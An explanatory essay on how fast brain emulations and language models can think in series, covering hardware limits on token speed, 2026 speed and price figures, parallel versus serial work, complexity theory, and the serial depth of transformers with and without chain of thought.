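*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a future economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. Hanson treats an em's speed as something its owner can buy. Neurons work in parallel, so an owner can make an em think twice as fast by spreading it over twice as much hardware. This doubles the cost per hour, but the em also does twice as much thinking, so each day of its experience costs the same. An owner with less money can have several ems take turns on the same hardware, so that each runs more slowly.

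Hanson expected the cost of running an em to stay roughly proportional to its speed up to about a million times human speed, and to rise faster than speed beyond that. Running an em very slowly would save little money, because storing it would still cost something.

If a day of thinking costs the same at many speeds, the choice of speed depends on other considerations. Hanson assumed that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. He expected managers to run faster than the ems they supervise, and ems with physical bodies to run at speeds that suit those bodies.

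Signal delay is a reason not to go much faster. People take about a tenth of a second to react to something. For an em at 1,000 times human speed, the reaction time is 0.1 ms, long enough for light to travel 15 km and back, so ems across a city could talk without noticing a delay. At a million times human speed, the distance falls to 15 metres, and a conversation with someone across the street would have noticeable pauses.

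Existing simulations support Hanson's assumption about cost only over a limited range. Feng and colleagues' model ran almost four times faster on four times as many computers, but the simulation of a square millimetre of cortex stopped getting faster at about 20 times the speed of real cortex. No simulation that calculates in steps of 0.1 ms could run a million times faster than a brain, because each step would have to finish in 0.1 nanoseconds, half a clock cycle of a 5 GHz processor. Running 1,000 times faster is just about possible if the shortest delay between neurons is 1 ms, an exchange between computers takes 1 microsecond, and the calculations take almost no time.

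Brain models also use a lot of energy. Schöfmann and colleagues' chips use 13 nanojoules each time a spike crosses a synapse. A network with 100 trillion synapses, whose neurons fire 3.2 times per second, would need about 4 megawatts to run in real time. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each simulated day would cost about $10,000. Running the network at 1,000 times that speed would take 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

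A speedup of about 20 may already be possible for a network of simple neurons the size of a human brain. By the same figures, it would take about 1.3 million Graphcore chips and 100 megawatts, and the connections between the chips would have to be fast enough. A speedup of several hundred would require much faster communication between chips or analogue hardware on an enormous scale. If an emulation needs neurons as detailed as those in the mouse-cortex simulation, engineers would first need a 32-fold speedup to reach real time, even for a cortex with about a two-thousandth as many neurons as a human one.

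## How fast do language models think in practice?

At standard speed, the leading language models of late 2026 write about 50 to 100 tokens per second, or roughly 40 to 75 English words. People read silently at about four words per second and speak at two or three. The fastest service for a large commercial model writes up to 750 tokens per second. Whole tasks speed up less than writing does, because models also spend time on other things.

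### One token at a time

A language model first reads its prompt. Because the whole prompt is available at the start, the model can process all its tokens in parallel. It stores some numbers about each token in a key-value cache for later use.

The model then writes one token at a time. Each forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. The extended text is the input for the next pass.

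Language models therefore read much faster than they write. Epoch AI timed how long several models take to start a one-word answer after prompts of different lengths. By its estimate, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol needs about 15 seconds to read a prompt of 850,000 tokens, or 56,000 tokens per second. It writes only 56 to 74 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. A person would need about 44 hours to read the same prompt. But the model reads quickly because it handles many tokens at once, so this speed doesn't help with steps that must be done one after another.

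### What fills the time for each token

To produce a token, the chips read the model's weights from memory, do arithmetic with them, and exchange results with each other.

When a model runs on one chip or a few, reading the weights takes most of the time. An ordinary GPU has to fetch them again for every token, which sets a limit on speed for a model that writes one token per pass:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

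Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read per second, and the size is the number of bytes of weights that the model uses for each token. Llama 3 70B is an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put its size at 140 gigabytes when each weight takes up two bytes. An NVIDIA H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so going through the weights once takes 42 milliseconds, and the limit is 24 tokens per second. (An H100 only holds 80 gigabytes, so in reality the model needs at least two.)

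The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Each of the 70 billion weights is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 140 billion operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, so it would finish these in 0.14 milliseconds. When it serves a single user, its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. It could serve about 300 users with each read of the weights before the arithmetic took as long as the read.

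Splitting the weights across several chips lets the chips read them in parallel. Eight H100s can read all the weights in 5.3 milliseconds, which raises the limit to nearly 190 tokens per second, not counting the time the chips need to exchange results.

### Why adding GPUs eventually slows a model down

In his 2025 model of these costs, Erdil calculated how fast GPUs could run a language model if money were no object. The simplest version makes these assumptions:

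- The model uses all its weights for every token, and the text is short.
- The chips exchange results four times per layer.
- The messages are so small that only their delay matters, and each hop from one GPU to the next takes 1 microsecond.
- With n GPUs, about √n of them take part in each exchange, and the results travel around the group twice.

Write R for the time one GPU would need to read all the weights. Write H for the number of layers times the number of exchanges per layer times the time per hop. Then:

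time per token = 2H(√n − 1) + R/n

The first part is the time for exchanges, which grows as the group gets larger. The second is the reading time, which shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of GPUs and the shortest possible time:

best n = (R/H)^(2/3)

minimum time per token = 3 × H^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2H

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so H is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds, and R is 42 milliseconds. The best number of GPUs is 26. The other rows of this table follow from the same formula:

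| H100 GPUs | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

With the number of GPUs that makes the model fastest, the GPUs already spend more time exchanging results than reading from memory. Adding more GPUs makes the model slower.

Delays between chips therefore matter more than memory bandwidth. For large models, doubling the bandwidth raises the top speed by only about 26%, while halving the time per hop raises it by almost 60%. Erdil found support for this in chips from the company Groq, which read their memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100. The formula predicts a speedup of the cube root of 24, or 2.9, and in 2024 Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest one on NVIDIA chips.

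If GPUs could exchange data instantly, an operator could use eight times as many of them to make a model four times faster, at only twice the cost per token, and could repeat this indefinitely. Erdil concluded that the delay in these exchanges is the main reason companies don't run language models much faster.

Larger models also tend to have more layers, which means more exchanges. Erdil estimated that speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at best, so the largest model had 68 times as many weights as the smallest and took eight times as long per token.

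A fuller version of the model adds the time needed to start each program and each data exchange, the limited bandwidth between chips, and a rental price of $2 per hour for each H100. In this version, Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights of one byte each, can write 61 tokens per second for $1.31 per million tokens, and at most 122 tokens per second at any price. Both speeds include speculative decoding, a shortcut in which a small model drafts text for the large one.

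Erdil also compared three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The top speed for Llama 3 70B, with one byte per weight, was 105 tokens per second on the V100 (2017), 132 on the A100 (2020) and 152 on the H100 (2022). Throughput grew much faster than this top speed over those years.

### What better engineering could achieve

*Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), by Davies, Crago and two of their NVIDIA colleagues, found a much higher ceiling with a similar method. Their model, LIMINAL, takes the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time and adds the time chips spend synchronising. It covers both existing chips and possible future designs.

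With 128 chips that each read 4 terabytes per second, about what current memory allows, one user of Llama 3.1 405B would get 776 tokens per second when the text is 4,000 tokens long. At 128,000 tokens the speed falls to 743, because the chips have to read a larger key-value cache. Davies and colleagues put the ceiling at about 750 tokens per second.

This is six times Erdil's maximum for the same model, mostly because of different assumptions about synchronisation. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. In Erdil's fuller model, each layer needs four exchanges that take at least 6.8 microseconds each, and four multiplications that take 4 microseconds each to start. These add up to 5.4 milliseconds per token. A model that writes one token per pass could therefore never exceed about 180 tokens per second, even if reading the weights took no time. LIMINAL assumes three exchanges of 1.5 microseconds per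 layer, for a total of 0.57 milliseconds per token.

Erdil's figures describe ordinary software on the GPUs of the time, while LIMINAL's describe what careful engineering might achieve. Recent progress supports LIMINAL's figures. For example, Shen and colleagues' program combined results from four chips in 2.37 microseconds, though LIMINAL assumes a shorter time for 128 chips.

In LIMINAL's formula, cutting each exchange from 1.5 to 0.2 microseconds would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 776 to about 1,250 tokens per second, while slowing it to 10 microseconds would reduce the speed to about 220. Davies and colleagues estimate that upcoming types of memory, or chips that store all the weights internally, could reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second even with long texts. As memory gets faster, synchronisation takes up a larger share of the time.

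The LIMINAL paper concludes that hardware alone will not get large models to 10,000 tokens per second. Reaching that speed would take smaller models, shorter texts, or methods that write several tokens at once. Taalas's figure of 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 would be an exception, but it is for chips with the model's weights built in, which LIMINAL does not cover.

LIMINAL is also optimistic in some ways. It ignores delays caused by software and assumes that chips always fetch data before they need it.

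### Ways round the limit

**Speculative decoding.** A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This saves time because the large model can process the drafted tokens in parallel, reading its weights only once. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the program keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. It discards everything from the first rejected token onward and draws a replacement for that token using the large model's probabilities, adjusted for the small model's. The resulting text has the same statistics as if the large model had written it alone.

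If each token has a chance a of passing, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass of the large model as:

(1 − a^k) / (1 − a)

If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being accepted, a five-token draft yields an average of 3.36 tokens per pass of the large model. Suppose the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1. A round then takes 15 milliseconds, so the pair writes 224 tokens per second instead of 100. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models, and estimated that the method could double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, at about 12% higher cost per token. Longer drafts soon stop helping, because at an 80% acceptance rate even an endless draft would yield an average of only five tokens per pass.

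Like searching a sorted list with many processors at once, speculative decoding shortens a chain of steps by doing extra work.

**Memory on the chip.** Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory right beside them. Cerebras (2026) puts the total memory bandwidth at 21 petabytes per second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100. Large models don't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras gives each wafer a group of layers and passes each token's data from one wafer to the next. This avoids much of the synchronising within layers that GPUs have to do.

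At this bandwidth, a wafer could read its entire memory in about 2 microseconds, and 25 wafers doing so one after another would take about 50 microseconds. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1,333 microseconds, so most of that time must go to delays other than reading weights.

Wafers are also expensive for the amount of data they hold. Davies and colleagues estimated that, when speed doesn't matter, designs that keep all their memory on the chip produce only about a tenth as much output per watt as other designs. The estimate comes from NVIDIA, which sells the competing kind of chip, but the trade-off between speed and efficiency is real.

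**Diffusion models** start with a block of blank or scrambled tokens and improve the whole block in several passes. If a model finishes 256 tokens in 32 passes, it averages eight tokens per pass. The passes still have to happen in order, but there are fewer passes than tokens. Artificial Analysis measured Mercury 2.5, a diffusion model from the company Inception, at 1,178 tokens per second.

**Smaller models.** A smaller model's weights take less time to read, and it usually has fewer layers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (February 2026) announced that a smaller version of a programming model ran at more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. Many large models get some of the same benefit by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, is one of them. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter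 AI model* (2026), it reached 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs.

### Speeds and prices in late 2026

The table shows speeds Artificial Analysis measured in early November 2026. Most models have several settings for how much they reason before answering, and the ranges cover these settings. The score is each model's best result on Artificial Analysis' index of overall ability. The word counts assume three words for every four tokens, which is typical of English prose. The forum comment that converted 50 tokens to about 20 words used a lower ratio.

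| Model | Tokens per second | Words per second | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 50–67 | 40–50 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 54–70 | 40–50 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 77–94 | 60–70 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 89–99 | 65–75 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 156–235 | 120–175 | 36 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | 428 | 320 | 14 |
| Mercury 2.5 (Inception) | 1,178 | 880 | none given |
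| Celeris-1 (Celeris) | 1,581 | 1,190 | none given |

An average typist writes about 0.7 words per second and a fast one about two. GPT-6 Astra writes at least 20 times as fast as a fast typist, about 15 to 20 times as fast as people speak, and 10 times as fast as they read. A few years ago, 10 tokens per second was enough for a chatbot, because people could hardly read faster than that. Erdil notes that this speed was no longer enough once models began to reason at length before answering and to work through long tasks on their own.

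The fastest models in the table are not the most capable ones. Until 2026, a customer who wanted very high speed usually had to accept a weaker model. In August 2026, OpenAI offered a few customers GPT-5.6 Sol, then its best model, at up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). That is up to 14 times its standard speed and about 140 times as fast as a person reads. Cerebras says the model has the same weights and numerical precision as the standard version.

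More widely available fast services offer a smaller speedup. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs Claude Opus 5.5 at up to 2.5 times its usual speed, which would be about 200 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This speed has become much cheaper. In February 2026, Anthropic charged six times the normal price to make Claude Opus 4.6 run 2.5 times faster, according to *7th February 2026* (Willison, 2026). By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the same speedup for the company's newest model at twice the normal price, $80 instead of $40 per million tokens written. OpenAI charges a similar premium. Its price list gives $50 per million tokens written for GPT-6 Astra, and Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* gives $100 for the fast version.

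At 60 tokens per second, GPT-6 Astra writes 216,000 tokens in an hour, for $10.80. A fast typist would need more than 22 hours to type that much. At 200 tokens per second and $40 per million tokens, an hour of Claude Opus 5.5 in fast mode costs about $29. These costs exclude charges for input tokens.

Near a model's maximum speed, a small gain can require far more energy per token. Davies and colleagues calculated that Llama 3 70B could write 2,059 tokens per second for a single user on 128 chips. At 1,913 tokens per second per user, the chips could serve many users at once and produce nearly 30 times as much text per watt.

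### Why tokens are an imperfect unit of thought

A model does one forward pass for each token, whether that token is a comma or the digit that decides the answer, so the number of tokens measures how much the model wrote rather than how much progress it made.

The same model can take very different amounts of time to answer while writing at a similar speed. In early November, Claude Opus 5.5 took about 11 seconds to begin its answer at its lowest reasoning setting and 627 seconds at its highest, though it wrote 78 tokens per second at the lowest setting and 94 at the highest. Most of the extra ten minutes presumably went into reasoning, and at 94 tokens per second that is enough time to write more than 50,000 tokens. The index score rose from 35 at the lowest setting to 59 at the highest.

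A model that writes more tokens per second can take longer to finish a task. On 23 November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed 31.4 minutes per task for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 25.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, both at their highest settings. Earlier that month, Sonnet had written 139 tokens per second and Opus 94. Sonnet probably needed many more tokens to finish, and it still scored lower than Opus. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of all and took 41.5 minutes per task.

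A better way to measure the speedup factor is to compare how long a person and a machine take to finish the same work to the same standard.

### Timing whole tasks

The clearest way to see what serial speed adds is to run the same model on the same tasks at two speeds, as Cerebras did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The fast version finished 5.6 times faster than the standard one on tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal, financial and engineering documents. It was 6.9 times faster on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Cerebras sells the hardware and chose the tasks, so typical gains may be smaller.

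Even so, both are well below the 14-fold gain in writing speed. Amdahl's law helps explain why. If writing became exactly 14 times faster and nothing else changed, a 5.6-fold gain means that writing took up about 88% of the original time. The other 12% went to things like running programs and opening files, so even infinitely fast writing would speed up these tasks by a factor of less than nine. For the exam questions, where models spend more of their time reasoning, the limit would be about 13. Writing speed may have actually risen less than 14-fold, in which case both limits are higher.

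These tests compare a model with itself, but large programming projects allow a rougher comparison with people. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude had translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

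Typing that much code would take a person far longer. If lines average 40 characters and the new version is about as long as the old one, the new version contains about 21 million characters. A person typing ten characters per second without pausing would need almost 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks. That is nearly ten times as long as the whole project took, and it doesn't include time to read the old code, think about the new code, or test it.

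*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by the newsletter Engineer's Codex in November 2026, reports a second case, in which GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot programming agent in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. One engineer did most of the work with AI, supported by a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, the project finished about three to seven times sooner, with much less human labour. This is one participant's guess, and nobody did the project the old way for comparison, so it gives only a rough idea of the gain.

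### One fast agent or many at once

Neither project shows how much of the gain came from serial speed. Companies can also finish sooner by running many AI agents in parallel, and translating a program suits this well because different agents can work on different files.

At about four characters per token, the finished code for Bun is roughly 5 million tokens long. One copy of a model that writes 60 tokens per second could write it in about 25 hours. In 11 days it could write more than ten times as much, which leaves some room for reasoning and corrections. A single agent might therefore have been enough if it seldom had to wait, but many slower agents could also have finished in the same time.

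The difference matters for work that is harder to divide. Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of human thinking, and the longest chain of dependent steps within it takes 100 hours. The bounds on running time from the theory of parallel computing then give these results:

| Who does the work | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 hours |
| 50 agents at human speed | 100 to 120 hours |
| One agent at 10 times human speed | 100 hours |
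| 50 agents at 10 times human speed | 10 to 12 hours |

The second and third rows look almost the same from outside, but they respond differently to more spending. Adding agents that work at human speed can never bring the time below 100 hours, whereas a single agent 20 times as fast as a person would finish in 50.

Companies can add agents much more easily than they can make each one faster. A customer with a standard subscription can run dozens of copies of a model at once, while the fast services of late 2026 offer 2.5 times the usual speed, or 14 times for a few customers. When a project finishes in days instead of months, parallel work may explain much of the difference.

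## Which problems need many steps in a row, and how many can AI models take?

Some problems seem to need long chains of steps, each depending on the one before. Examples are working out the output of a large logic circuit and predicting where many colliding balls will end up. Most computer scientists believe that no practical number of processors can shorten these chains much, but nobody has proved it. A language model takes a few thousand steps in a row for each token, and it can take millions by writing out its reasoning.

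### NC and P

Computer scientists classify problems by how solution time grows with input size, n. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

The class NC contains the problems that many processors can solve much faster than one can. For an input of size n, the time may grow only as a fixed power of log n, and the number of processors only as a fixed power of n. For a million items, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, or 20 rounds for a million numbers, so addition is in NC.

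Every problem in NC is also in P, because a single processor can do the work of many by taking their steps in turn. No one knows whether P contains any other problems. Liu and colleagues define an inherently serial problem as one outside NC, and they assume, as most theorists do, that P contains some.

The P-complete problems are the best candidates for being inherently serial. A problem in P is P-complete if a parallel computer can quickly translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for everything in P, so if any problem in P is inherently serial, all the P-complete problems are.

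The standard example is the circuit value problem, which Richard Ladner proved P-complete in 1975. Given a circuit of logic gates and the values on its input wires, the task is to find the circuit's output. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, since each gate depends on the results of earlier ones. If a million gates form a single chain, this takes a million steps. Some circuits are easy, such as one that is very wide but only ten gates deep, but P-completeness concerns methods that have to work for every circuit.

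Nobody has shown that repeated squaring, the basis of time-lock puzzles, is P-complete, so a shortcut for it might exist even if P and NC are different.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026, researchers settled several old questions in complexity theory, including whether bipartite matching is in NC. The problem is to decide whether two groups of people can be paired off so that everyone gets a partner they are willing to date. Theorists have had a fast parallel method since the 1980s, but it uses random numbers and succeeds only with high probability. In June, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that five researchers had removed the need for randomness.

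In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP are different. These are classes of polynomials, which are formulas built from variables and numbers by adding and multiplying. VP contains the polynomials of moderate degree (the highest total power in the formula) that can be computed with a moderate number of additions and multiplications. The proof shows that some important polynomials need too many operations to be in VP, but it does not show that any problem needs a long chain of steps.

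The older fact that any calculation in VP has an equivalent with a depth of only about (log n)² matters more here. Another post on Computational Complexity, the blog by two theorists that published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), explains this result. A long chain of additions and multiplications is therefore not enough to make a problem serial. The shortcut doesn't apply to repeated squaring, because each squaring doubles the degree, which reaches 2^1,000,000 after a million squarings.

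Whether NC equals P was apparently still an open question in early December 2026. According to the same Computational Complexity post, the separation of VP from VNP is the year's most important result in the field so far, but it gives theorists no technique for separating the traditional classes.

### Following a list of pointers

Some problems seem to need many steps in a row but don't. Suppose a list has eight entries, and each entry gives the position of the next one to visit. The task is to start at position 1 and find where you are after a given number of moves. One person with the list has to look up the entries one at a time, so a million moves would take a million lookups.

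A faster method uses one processor per entry. In each round, every processor looks up where its entry leads, then where that entry leads, and updates its own entry to point there. After one round each entry points two moves ahead, after two rounds four, and after three rounds eight.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move ahead | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
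| Two moves ahead | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Four moves ahead | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Eight moves ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Starting from position 1, the slow method visits 4, 6, 5 and 3, and the table also gives 3 as the position after four moves. For a list of a million entries, 20 rounds are enough to look more than a million moves ahead. The total number of lookups rises from a million to at least 20 million, but the chain becomes about 50,000 times shorter.

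The method works because a pointer can lead to only a million places, so the processors can prepare an answer for each. The same method would work for squaring numbers with a modulus of 55, using a table of 55 remainders. But a 2,048-bit modulus allows up to 2^2,048 remainders, and nobody could store a table that large. The difficulty of a chain therefore depends on the number of possible inputs to each step as well as on the chain's length.

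### Why a single forward pass is limited

Nearly all large language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention collects information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes it. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a circuit of fixed depth can do everything a single forward pass does, if the model rounds its numbers to a limited number of digits. The circuit may use gates that check whether most of their inputs are on, and it may get wider as the prompt grows, but it never gets deeper. Theorists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰, a small part of NC.

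If the number of rounds a problem needs keeps growing with its size, one forward pass can solve it only up to some size, which the result doesn't specify. Following a million pointers takes 20 rounds of doubling, and a model with 60 layers might in principle fit all 20 into one pass. The limits are also partly conjectural, because theorists have not proved that problems such as circuit value lie outside TC⁰.

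*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an even tighter limit for models whose numbers keep the same precision however long the prompt is. With a long enough prompt, such a model can't tell in one pass whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones.

### How chain of thought lifts the limit

A model can take more steps by writing a chain of thought, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. This carries an intermediate result from the last layer back to the first, so the model can continue from there.

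Li and colleagues proved that with T intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute the output of any circuit with up to about T gates. Their construction uses one token per gate. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, 0 and 1. One gate reverses the first input, and a second gate checks whether that result and the second input are both 1. The model's first pass looks up the first input, reverses it and writes 1. The next pass looks up this 1 and the second input, finds that both are 1, and writes 1 as the answer.

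The content of the tokens matters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, a model wrote a row of dots before answering, one for each token a worked solution would have used. It did no better than when it answered immediately. According to the theory, this is because a dot doesn't carry an intermediate result to the next pass.

Very short chains add little power. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. A wide, shallow circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from the ones before. For 100 tokens there are about 10^30 possible chains, too many for this to work. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, similarly finds that a chain adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, but much more if it grows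 in proportion to the prompt's length.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. In Li and colleagues' construction, the weights can also differ for each input length. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on four tasks, with and without a chain of thought. A third version had the intermediate results as extra training targets but could not use them as input for later steps. This tested whether a chain of thought helps only because it gives the model more to learn from.

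One task was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. The models did this well with a chain of thought, but without one they were usually right only about 20% of the time, the same as guessing. A model with a single layer could learn repeated squaring when it wrote out each result. Models with a chain of thought also did better than models with extra training targets on all the tasks the researchers considered serial, especially when the models had few layers.

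Some of those tasks are in NC, so they aren't inherently serial in that sense. Rearrangements can be combined in pairs, just as numbers can be added in pairs, so a million of them can be combined in 20 rounds. The squaring task used prime moduli below 1,000, for which Euler's shortcut is easy to use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this version doesn't strictly meet the conditions under which cryptographers think squaring is hard. The experiments show that a shallow network without a chain of thought can fail even on problems of modest depth.

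### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that many important problems for AI, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, are inherently serial. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that further progress on these problems requires more steps in a row, and that more parallel computing is not enough.

Part of their case is mathematical. Rule 110 is a simple system in which each cell in a row is on or off, and eight rules determine its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's state many steps later is P-complete. In 1982, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli used an imaginary billiard-ball computer to show that moving balls can act as logic gates. A fast parallel method for predicting any arrangement of colliding balls would therefore give a fast parallel method for predicting any circuit.

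These results concern the hardest cases, and some cases are much easier. For example, a ball that hits nothing moves in a straight line, so a formula gives its position at any later time in a few steps. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or give a close enough answer. They also restrict the hypothesis to problems roughly within P, because for harder problems the total amount of computation becomes the main obstacle.

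Their argument about mathematics questions is weaker. They compare school word problems to circuits of additions and multiplications, for which the general problem is P-complete. But most word problems need only a few operations, and if the degree stays moderate, the result about VP implies that a shallow calculation exists. Advanced mathematics may well need long chains of steps, for example because the choice of what to try next depends on what has just failed, but the comparison with circuits does not prove this.

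The hypothesis also has some experimental support. In experiments that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers trained networks to control simulated bodies. On the most complex body, a humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096, so doubling the depth helped more than making each layer 16 times wider. In the board game Hex, programs played better when they searched more positions before each move. The Hex result is less direct evidence, since several processors can share a search.

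Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on diffusion models, which refine a whole answer in repeated passes. If one pass can solve only TC⁰ problems, the model can't solve anything harder with more passes, even infinitely many. In one experiment they cite, a diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. The theorem assumes that training has brought the model close to the ideal solution and that the complexity of the answer does not grow with the problem, so it doesn't rule out every design. Still, the high speed of some diffusion models may not help much with long chains of reasoning.

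### How deep current models are

Counting layers gives only a rough measure of depth, because each layer contains many smaller steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count operations that take at most two inputs, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a forward pass is the length of the longest chain of these operations from input to output. By this measure, adding 1,000 numbers has a depth of ten, because many pairs can be added at the same time.

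The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, calculated limits for Google's open Gemma 3 models at the longest text each can handle:

| Model | Weights | Greatest possible depth per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Longer texts add relatively few steps; for the smallest model, each doubling of the text's length adds eight.

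These figures are upper bounds, since a cleverer arrangement might do the same calculation in fewer steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, obtained a much lower bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights and add the results. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, d numbers representing each token within the network, and a text of S tokens, they give this approximation, in which both logarithms are rounded up:

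depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a d of 1,152 and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. The formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, which is close to the result of the detailed calculation.

Sheffield and colleagues, mostly at Redwood Research, found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights they use per token. A model that uses 16 times as many weights is therefore only about twice as deep. If the computing power used for training keeps growing fivefold each year, and developers divide it between larger models and more data in the usual way, depth would grow about 22% per year, doubling every three to four years.

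No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this count. Developers of closed models rarely publish such figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A larger depth does not always mean more reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 steps come from one procedure that repeatedly rescales groups of only 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure, because the procedure has no learned weights and could not carry out complicated reasoning.

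Chain of thought adds far more steps than extra layers have. A model whose forward pass is 5,000 steps deep can take up to 50 million steps in a row by writing 10,000 tokens. At the projected rate of growth, the depth of one forward pass would take almost half a century to increase 10,000-fold.

### Looped models and latent reasoning

Some designs add steps between tokens. A looped transformer runs data through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Four loops make the pass four times as deep without adding weights, but the pass also takes about four times as long because the layers still have to run one after another. Looping lets a model do more work before each token, but doesn't by itself increase the number of steps per second.

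Latent reasoning replaces some of the written tokens. In COCONUT, a design from Meta, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer straight back into the first, without turning them into a token. A chain of 1,000 such steps is 1,000 times as deep as one forward pass. A chain of 1,000 written tokens is about as deep and takes about the same time.

A model can pass more information from one step to the next if it passes on its internal numbers instead of a token. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from 262,144 possibilities, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The numbers that represent a token inside the model take up 18,432 bits, about 1,000 times as much. A model that passes these numbers on might need fewer steps for the same problem, because it doesn't have to reduce every intermediate result to a single token. How much this helps depends on how well the model learns to use the extra capacity.

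Recurrent layers also add depth. They carry information directly from each token to the next, so the longest chain of steps grows with the length of the text as well as the number of layers. But a fully recurrent layer can't read a prompt in parallel, so it needs 850,000 steps to read a prompt of 850,000 tokens. Many newer designs, such as Mamba, use a simpler kind of recurrence that can be computed in parallel, but it adds only moderately to their depth.

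### Brains and models in the same unit

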